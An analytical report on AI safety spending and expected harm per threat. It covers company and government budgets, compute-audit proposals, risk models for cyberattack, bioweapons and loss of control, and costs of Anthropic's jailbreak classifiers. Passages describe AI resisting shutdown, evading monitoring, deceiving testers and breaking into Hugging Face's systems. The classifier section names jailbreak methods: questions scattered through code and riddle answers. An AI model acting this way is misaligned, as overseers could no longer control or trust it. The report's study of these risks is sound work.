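OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised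 amount.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because "to date" limited it to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. If its computing power also tripled each year, the promised 20 percent would be about 0.7 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI could have kept the promise and still be spending a smaller share on this work today than Anthropic reports for safety as a whole.

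No public figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent exists for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so their current safety shares are unknown. It would be a mistake to assume they resemble Anthropic's, because a company with an embarrassing figure has less reason to publish it.

### Counting people

Staff numbers are another way to measure the same budgets. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Stephen McAleese, who tallies staff across the field, including nonprofits, estimated about 1,100 for 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work. The two estimates are compatible if most of the people McAleese counted work outside the leading companies, but both are rough and depend on who counts as a safety worker.

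Headcount and compute can give very different impressions of a budget. Suppose 300 safety staff each cost an employer $1 million a year, which is high for many jobs and low for some star researchers. The total is $300 million, well below the rough estimate for safety compute at Anthropic alone, so adding up salaries misses a large part of the cost. At a nonprofit that studies policy, however, salaries are nearly the whole budget, and counting only compute would leave out almost all the spending.

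Outside analysts have trouble dividing AI companies' spending even into ordinary categories. Epoch AI tried to split the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Splitting each category into safety and other work would require information that only the companies have.

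### What counts as safety spending

Much of the disagreement about totals comes from work that serves both safety and a company's commercial interests. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reduces some kinds of harm and is also what customers pay for. Securing a model against theft keeps it away from criminals and also protects the company's property. A company that wants to look responsible can include all of this work in its safety total, while a critic can leave it out.

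In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a rule that would slow AI progress by limiting the compute companies spend on making models more capable, so they try to define that work. They don't think anyone can measure whether each activity speeds up progress, so they count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They worry less about wrongly restricting a harmless project than about letting a company relabel a dangerous one. They also ignore activities that use little compute.

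Both choices make sense for a speed limit, but they make the resulting figures a poor measure of safety spending. The figures leave out projects that serve both purposes and policy teams that use almost no computing power. A company would probably report a lower safety share under this definition than under its own.

A better way to measure cost-effectiveness is to subtract the money value of a safety measure's other benefits from its cost, as Morrall did for safety regulations. If a training method costs $10 million and makes the product $8 million more valuable, the safety it provides costs $2 million. If it makes the product $12 million more valuable, the safety is free, and the company should use the method whatever its views on risk. However, nobody outside the company could check the $8 million figure, and a safety team bidding for chips has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

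The choice of denominator causes more confusion. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4 percent for other R&D, and 4 percent for classifiers that detect customer misuse. Most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. If the other R&D is all safety research, then safety takes 4 percent of total compute, 6 percent of R&D compute, or 8 percent of total compute if the classifiers also count. A journalist could accurately report any of these as the share used for safety. Whether the classifiers count matters particularly when comparing threats. They mostly guard against misuse, so leaving them out makes a company look more concerned with loss of control than it is.

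### Governments

Government budgets are small by comparison and much easier to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, had about £66 million a year as of 2025. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still funds research on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, with money from several partners, including Anthropic.

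The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, under its earlier name. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The centre can do more than its budget suggests, because it borrows experts from other agencies and companies give it free access to their models.

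The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff by 2025, but they also handle industrial policy and research, so not all of their salaries count as safety spending. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks from these models, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

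Anthropic's safety compute probably costs more than the British and American institutes together. Even if only a third of its compute went to R&D, and only 2 percent of that counted as safety work under a strict definition, the cost would be about $270 million a year, compared with around $100 million for the two institutes' combined budgets. Governments don't necessarily do less good with their money, since an independent test can matter more than an internal one that costs the same. But public budgets account for only a small part of society's effort on AI safety.

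### The cost of complying with the law

Regulation barely appears in government budgets because companies pay for most of it. Morrall's and Tengs's figures for cars and chemicals were largely costs to companies.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, that costs €170,000 to develop. Outside verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a combined 5 to 9 percent of the development cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated in the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the cost study behind both estimates, objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many firms already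 did some of what the law required. The objection seems right insofar as a law's cost should include only the extra work it requires. Both estimates also predate the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of guarding against catastrophes.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act put most of their duties on the largest developers, which must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The cost of complying is not public, but it is probably small compared with these companies' research budgets. Fifty full-time staff at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual R&D spending at its first-half rate. Some of those staff would be writing safety plans anyway, because the leading companies published such plans before any law required them.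 A law that delayed a model's release would cost developers far more, in lost revenue rather than compliance spending.

### Foundations and the money from the listings

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the largest foundation in the field. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Most of the research areas it listed dealt with AI systems that deceive people, resist control or pursue the wrong goals. Its pandemic work has a separate budget, so its spending on preventing biological attacks isn't counted as AI spending, even where a measure such as DNA screening would stop attackers whether or not they used a chatbot.

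One of its grants, $36 million for the research nonprofit Redwood Research, shows why grants and company spending are hard to separate. The foundation paid to build up expertise that a company later needed. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Adding the foundation's grants to Redwood's own spending would count the same $36 million twice. Anthropic's contribution to the Alignment Project could also be counted twice, once in Anthropic's spending and once in the British fund.

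Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants, compiled from what funders and recipients have made public. Users can search it by funder or recipient, which makes double counting easier to spot. It can't include donors who give privately, and it doesn't cover companies' internal budgets because they aren't grants.

Far more money may be coming. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Berger compares this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion in 2025 to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how it would divide the money.

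The $40 billion is a projection and covers all causes, from malaria to the arts. If 1 percent went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, enough to transform a field that was excited by a $40 million call for proposals. One drawback, according to Stan, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices. A crash would cut funding for that scrutiny just when the companies had the strongest reasons to cut corners. Donors could reduce the problem by selling shares early and setting the money aside, though few people like to sell while the price is rising.

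### What is known and what isn't

The table below lists the main figures. "Disclosed" means the payer or recipient has made the amount public, including through a filing or grant announcement. The estimates vary widely in quality.

| Payer | Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety share of R&D compute, July 13–20, 2026 | About 6% | Estimated by the company |
| Anthropic | All compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Disclosed |
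| Anthropic | Safety compute in dollars | $0.8–1.6 billion a year | Estimated, very rough |
| OpenAI | Pledge for control of superhuman AI, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by then | Disclosed; amount delivered unknown |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Current safety share of compute | – | Unknown |
| Leading companies | Safety staff, 2026 | A few hundred | Estimated |
| UK | AI Security Institute, 2025 | About £66 million a year | Disclosed |
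| US | Predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2024 | Up to $10 million | Disclosed |
| EU | AI Office contracts for assessing model risks, 2025 | About €9 million | Disclosed |
| Firms in the EU | Compliance for one high-risk system | €9,000–14,500 | Estimated in 2021 |
| Frontier developers | Compliance with the California and New York laws | – | Unknown |
| Coefficient Giving | Call for technical safety research, 2025 | About $40 million | Disclosed as a plan |
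| Coefficient Giving | Grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Disclosed |
| New AI donors | Extra US philanthropy, all causes | About $40 billion a year | Projected |

A version of this table with a column for each threat model would be mostly blank, but stated priorities give some idea of how spending is divided. The American centre puts biological attack and cyberattack first, and the British institute puts them near the top. Most foundation money for technical research goes to loss of control. Everyday harm to users probably accounts for most of the cost of complying with the EU's high-risk rules, and companies also spend money on it through moderation and customer support, which are outside their research budgets. None of the three government bodies lists concentration of power among its headline priorities. None of this shows how much is spent on each threat, and for the companies,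 which spend the most, even the order is unknown.

### Making companies report their compute

Several proposals from late 2026 would fill part of the gap. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies should regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. His main aim is to make a slowdown of AI development enforceable. Auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. Compute is still easier to measure than the hours researchers spend thinking about safety. Mike Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute for a similar reason, calling it one of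 the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could report its use of computing power. It would log every job with its owner, the type and hours of chips used, and the code or model involved. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much capacity sat idle. It would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with the likely error, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, and they worry that companies could move work to someone else's chips or mislabel capabilities research.

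They think that with extra precautions, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That would be enough to catch a company that claimed to spend 20 percent of its compute on capabilities but spent 66 percent. An error of that size may still be too large for checking a safety budget. If it is a share of total compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other R&D in their example, and an auditor couldn't tell whether the company had doubled its safety research or ended it.

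Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations could help here. Anthropic says they will have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could read project plans as well as chip logs to judge what an ambiguous project is for.

The categories in these proposals separate safety from capabilities but don't divide safety by threat. But Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing short descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. Readers could then sort the projects by threat. If 12 of the 30 dealt with loss of control, the best estimate of its share of non-capabilities compute would be 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A year of fortnightly samples would shrink the margin to between 3 and 4 points if every draw were independent.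 The real margin would be wider because big projects would be drawn repeatedly, but the estimate would still be much better than having no figure.

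## Estimating the expected harm from each threat

Nobody records the harm that safety work prevents, so analysts have to estimate it. For most AI threats, they multiply several uncertain numbers.

### How analysts build an estimate

For harm that people cause deliberately, the usual formula is:

expected harm a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For accidents, the number of users or AI systems takes the place of attackers, and the number of uses takes the place of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives a method for estimating the harm due to AI. Analysts first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and multiply the factors together. Then they ask experts how much AI with certain abilities would change each factor, and multiply again. They subtract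 the first result from the second to get the harm due to AI.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their fullest example concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the most likely values give:

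10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Most of these numbers are themselves calculated from other estimates. For the figure of ten gangs, the team assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks, then estimated how many of them work in gangs of ten, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through flaws in public-facing software. The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, all of which must succeed. For example, a gang has a 60 percent chance of breaking in, then a 50 percent chance of getting its code to run, and at the end an 80 percent chance of encrypting the files.

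The team also gave a low and a high value for each number, meant as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The table below shows the product of all the low values and the product of all the high values.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang a year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 0.11% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
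| Harm a year | $29,000 | $102 million | $16 billion |

The highest result is more than 500,000 times the lowest, though no single number in the chain is uncertain by more than a factor of 40. This range is too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the width of the combined range on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, which here gives a range of about 170-fold. Uncertainty about the number of gangs contributes about half of that sum, so better police intelligence on gangs would improve the estimate more than better data on any one step of the attack. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who overrates hackers' skill will probably overrate it at every step.

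Small changes multiply in the same way. For the AI models of late 2025, the most likely values were 12 gangs, 215 attempts each, and chances of success at each step that multiply to 11 percent. If the damage per attack stays the same, yearly harm more than doubles to about $225 million, although none of the numbers behind it rose by more than a quarter.

Those values came from an AI model that simulated five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts who did the same exercise expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The AI-generated estimates put total harm between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, again from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If harm follows a lognormal distribution, as a product of many uncertain factors usually does, that range implies a median of about $125 million and a mean of about $450 million. Expected harm is the mean, so an analyst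 who reports the median would understate it by more than a factor of three.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They could check one part of their estimate, because ransom payments leave records. Their ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year, or roughly $600 million when scaled up to all the ransomware criminals they assumed. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in actual payments in 2024. The match is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and estimates for most AI threats can't be checked this way.

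### Everyday harm to users

The public evidence on this group of threats consists mostly of incident reports and lawsuits, although these threats should be the easiest to measure because millions of people already use the products in question. Stanford University's AI Index, using a public database of press and reader reports, counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The count mixes fake intimate images with chatbot conversations that preceded a death, and it depends on what journalists choose to cover. It also can't show whether AI use became more dangerous or only more common.

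Lawsuits contain much more detail, sometimes including whole conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. By the end of 2025, plaintiffs in the United States had blamed chatbots for around ten deaths. A court deciding whether a company is liable for one death has no reason to estimate how many similar deaths never led to a lawsuit, or how many people a chatbot persuaded to get help.

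Companies have better data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The figure measures how many users were in danger, but not whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, so about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die this way each year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots would cause 900 more deaths a year if they raised the risk by an average of 1 percent, or prevent 900 if they lowered it by as much. An effect that small wouldn't be noticeable in national statistics, and lawsuits can reveal only the harmful cases. A company could learn more by introducing a change to some users before others and comparing the two groups, though it would need a way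 to find out about deaths and injuries.

### Cyberattack

Cybercrime's large baseline makes AI's contribution hard to see. Most victims never report their losses. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *What a fool I was*, put reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, against estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimated the cost of all cybercrime for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world and added spending on defence. Their total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks this down into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra defence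 spending.

An AI-driven rise of 0.2 percent would therefore add $1 billion a year, which nobody could detect in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten. Analysts have to model AI's contribution rather than measure it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated the extra harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then guessed how many attempts AI would add to each and how often those would succeed. For ransomware against large companies, they started with 50,000 attempts a year and damage of $4 million per success. They assumed that AI would add 5,000 attempts and that 60 percent of these would succeed, causing $12 billion in extra harm. Across all ten kinds, they estimated that AI would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

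The 60 percent comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the AI model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the chances of success at each step of such an attack, they got 8.4 percent. They did not resolve the difference. Using the lower number would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because nearly three quarters of the harm in the harm model is assumed to come from phishing and other high-volume attacks that need little skill.

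A bigger omission is that the $67.9 billion estimate doesn't count the benefit of AI that finds flaws, filters phishing emails or detects intruders. If such tools cancelled 75 percent of the added harm from high-volume attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, or to about $6 billion if the baseline were also at the bottom of its interval. With no help from defensive AI and a baseline of $1 trillion, the total would be $136 billion. Newer models have since surpassed Mythos Preview, and both attackers and defenders can use them.

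Counts of software flaws are more current but a weaker measure of harm. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly double the previous year's number. However, some exploited flaws cause almost no damage, while others give attackers access to thousands of networks. Defenders found many of the remaining flaws first, and in those cases AI may have lowered the risk.

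None of these figures covers a cyberattack that kills many people. In a July 2026 report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe considers whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Past attacks therefore provide almost no basis for estimating its probability.

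### Biological attack

The same formula applies to biological attacks, but none of its terms can be estimated from records because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, but declined to assign numbers to them. They argue that no later event could correct a wrong guess, whereas an error about ransomware would eventually show up in the data.

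Their chain does help to show where AI matters most. If a would-be attacker has a 50 percent chance of making a sound plan, a 1 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10 percent chance of releasing the pathogen effectively, the overall chance is 0.05 percent. A chatbot that makes the plan perfect can only double that, to 0.1 percent, while help that raises laboratory success from 1 to 10 percent multiplies it by ten. Current models already do very well on tests of planning and written knowledge, so further progress on such tests adds little to the risk. Having several ways to obtain a pathogen also raises the chance of success, because an attacker who fails with one may try another.

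Analysts have no attack data, so they ask experts. The largest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. When the experts assumed that AI had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test, the median rose to 1.5 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent when the scenario also included safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

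If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, those chances would mean 300, 1,500 and 400 expected deaths a year. Real epidemics could be far larger. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI with certain abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. It equates this increase with 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that average, the survey's increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would mean about 17,000 extra deaths a year rather than 1,200.

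Forecasts of still larger disasters are harder to believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on predictions about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Experts' answers implied that the yearly chance would nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points from around 0.2 percent. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so the rise alone would mean at least 136,000 expected deaths a year, although AI is only one possible cause. The starting level is close to the 0.3 percent that a different panel later gave for an epidemic 800 times smaller. Both estimates can be right only if most human-caused epidemics would be global disasters.

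One experiment has directly measured part of the chain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

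Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. With AI, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without it, and people with AI tended to get further in the other tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or trained biologists, and it did not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

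Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people in the trial would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. They overestimated how easy the work was and probably how much AI would help. The epidemic forecasts come from similar people answering a harder question, which is a good reason to treat the 1.5 percent as a rough guess.

### Loss of control

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe two ways people could lose control of advanced AI. Companies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. AI systems might also seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The term p(doom) usually means the probability of human extinction this century, but some people include outcomes in which humans survive without any say over their future, so two people's estimates are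 comparable only if they use the same definition.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the danger into a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered the period up to 2070 and gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced abilities (65 percent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
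- Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways (65 percent).
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power (40 percent).
- The result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. AI has advanced quickly since then, and raising the first step's probability to 95 percent would raise the product to 7.5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The chain makes it easier to see where people disagree, but unlike with the ransomware chain, no one can look up the probability of any of its steps.

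AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16 percent because some people gave very high numbers. Another group answered the same question limited to cases where humans could not control AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording, or random differences between the groups, doubled the median.

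Professional background makes a larger difference. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting short-term political and economic events, the median was 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Although AI experts know the technology better, people who worry about AI may be more likely to choose that career. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but no one has a record on questions like this.

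With a world population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' answer amounts to an average of about 400,000 expected deaths a year until 2100, and the experts' answer to about 3 million. When Grace and colleagues limited their question to the next 100 years, the median was again 5 percent, or about 4 million expected deaths a year if all of those cases meant extinction. The risk is probably not spread evenly over time. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work, which range from 2027 to 2047.

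Tests of current models can show whether they deceive their users, evade monitoring or try to avoid being replaced. A failure proves that training did not prevent the behaviour, but a pass is weaker evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the model's failure rate in similar situations is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that carries out 100 million tasks a day could still fail up to 30,000 times a day. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently elsewhere. Even a perfectly measured failure rate would not show whether people would notice a failure in time, or whether a future model would successfully resist correction.

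AI that automates AI research could make loss of control more likely, but Anterola and colleagues did not attempt to model its harm because it has no precedent. They instead proposed a warning threshold, which a company would cross if its model made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Governments could use such a threshold to decide when to act, but it doesn't give funders an estimate of the harm in deaths or dollars.

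### Concentration of power

Almost nobody has published a probability for concentration of power, let alone an estimate of its expected harm. Part of the difficulty is defining what would count. A coup happens at an identifiable time, but when a government gradually uses AI to watch its opponents and replace disloyal officials, there may be no obvious point at which power has become concentrated. People would also disagree about who was the victim and who was the rightful ruler.

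Estimates for coups can start from the historical record. Political scientists have counted nearly 500 attempts since 1950, and about half succeeded. But most were in poor countries with weak governments, while the most powerful AI systems are in the United States and China. Many coups also fail because soldiers and officials refuse to take part, and AI could let a leader replace them with machines. The historical success rate may therefore be a poor guide to coups that use advanced AI.

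Governments and AI companies are best placed to estimate the chance that they or their executives will abuse power, but they have little reason to make such estimates and are unlikely to publish them. A funder therefore shouldn't read the lack of numbers as evidence that the danger is small.

### What a common unit leaves out

Comparing these threats requires a common unit, because the harm from epidemics is most naturally measured in lives, while cybercrime mostly costs money. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which makes the $67.9 billion in added cybercrime equivalent to about 4,800 deaths. Other values are just as defensible. The GovAI bioterrorism report values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. California's law on catastrophic AI risks covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion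 in damage, which suggests about $20 million per victim.

The conversion hides differences in the kind of harm. A thief can spend stolen money, whereas a death benefits nobody. Losing $10,000 can ruin a pensioner but barely affect a company. A count of lives also leaves out harm that doesn't kill, as well as everyone who would have been born if humanity had not gone extinct. Whether to count those people is a moral question that surveys of risk can't settle.

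Dollars are not a usable measure of harm for the largest disasters. Multiplying 8 billion people by $14.2 million gives about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. No one could pay that total, and the $14.2 million figure applies only to small risks.

The table reports each threat in the unit that its evidence supports. The figures for cyberattack and biological attack count only the harm that AI adds, except for the highest biological figure, which includes harm from other causes. The range for loss of control covers only the median answers of different groups, so it is much narrower than the range of individual answers, which run from almost zero to near certainty.

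| Threat | Range | Kind of evidence | How far the range spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm to users | Around ten deaths alleged in US lawsuits by the end of 2025; 900 deaths a year caused or prevented for each 1% change in users' suicide risk | Incident reports, court cases, company data on users in distress | Unknown, including whether chatbots raise or lower deaths overall |
| Cyberattack | $6 billion to $136 billion a year | Crime surveys for the baseline, guesses for AI's effect | About 20-fold |
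| Biological attack | 1,200 to 136,000 expected deaths a year | Expert forecasts, a risk model, one laboratory trial | About 100-fold |
| Loss of control | 400,000 to 4 million expected deaths a year | Surveys of researchers and forecasters | 10-fold between groups, far more between individuals |
| Concentration of power | No estimate | Records of past coups, arguments about how AI changes them | Unknown |

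## What particular measures cost and what they achieve

Money spent on safety buys an output, such as a filter, a trained researcher or a repaired program. The output changes a risk, for instance by making an attack less likely to succeed, and the lower risk means fewer deaths or smaller losses. Harm averted per dollar is therefore a product of three terms:

harm averted ÷ dollars = (output ÷ dollars) × (change in risk ÷ output) × (harm averted ÷ change in risk)

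Calculating the result requires all three terms. Car safety analysts could estimate all of them because they had crash records. For AI measures, there is usually evidence of the output but not of how much it changes the risk.

### Filters against weapons questions

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with a chatbot and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer questions it would normally refuse.

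Constitutional classifiers are among the few AI safety measures with published costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the chatbot. That version also burdened customers by wrongly refusing an extra 0.38 percent of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three newer ones. The older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply. Attackers got past it by scattering a question through a piece of computer code, or by asking the chatbot to answer in riddles that looked harmless without the question. The first new design reads the prompt and reply together, which makes it harder to evade but takes 50% more computation. The second uses a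 small model to screen everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges, a tenth of the total, to a larger model. The third replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes, so screening adds almost no computation.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary queries refused |
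|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The latest classifiers use 3.5 percent as much computing as the older ones, which used far less than the chatbot itself. If the older system added about 23.7 percent to the chatbot's computing, the latest adds about 0.8 percent. The refusal figures include people who really were asking for help with a weapon, so at most 0.05 percent of queries are wrongly refused, or 500,000 in a billion.

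The fall in cost is much more certain than the gain in safety, because the evidence that the latest design is safer is weaker than it looks in the table. A serious jailbreak here means one that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence of an improvement. However, the systems guarded different chatbots, and the tests offered different rewards.

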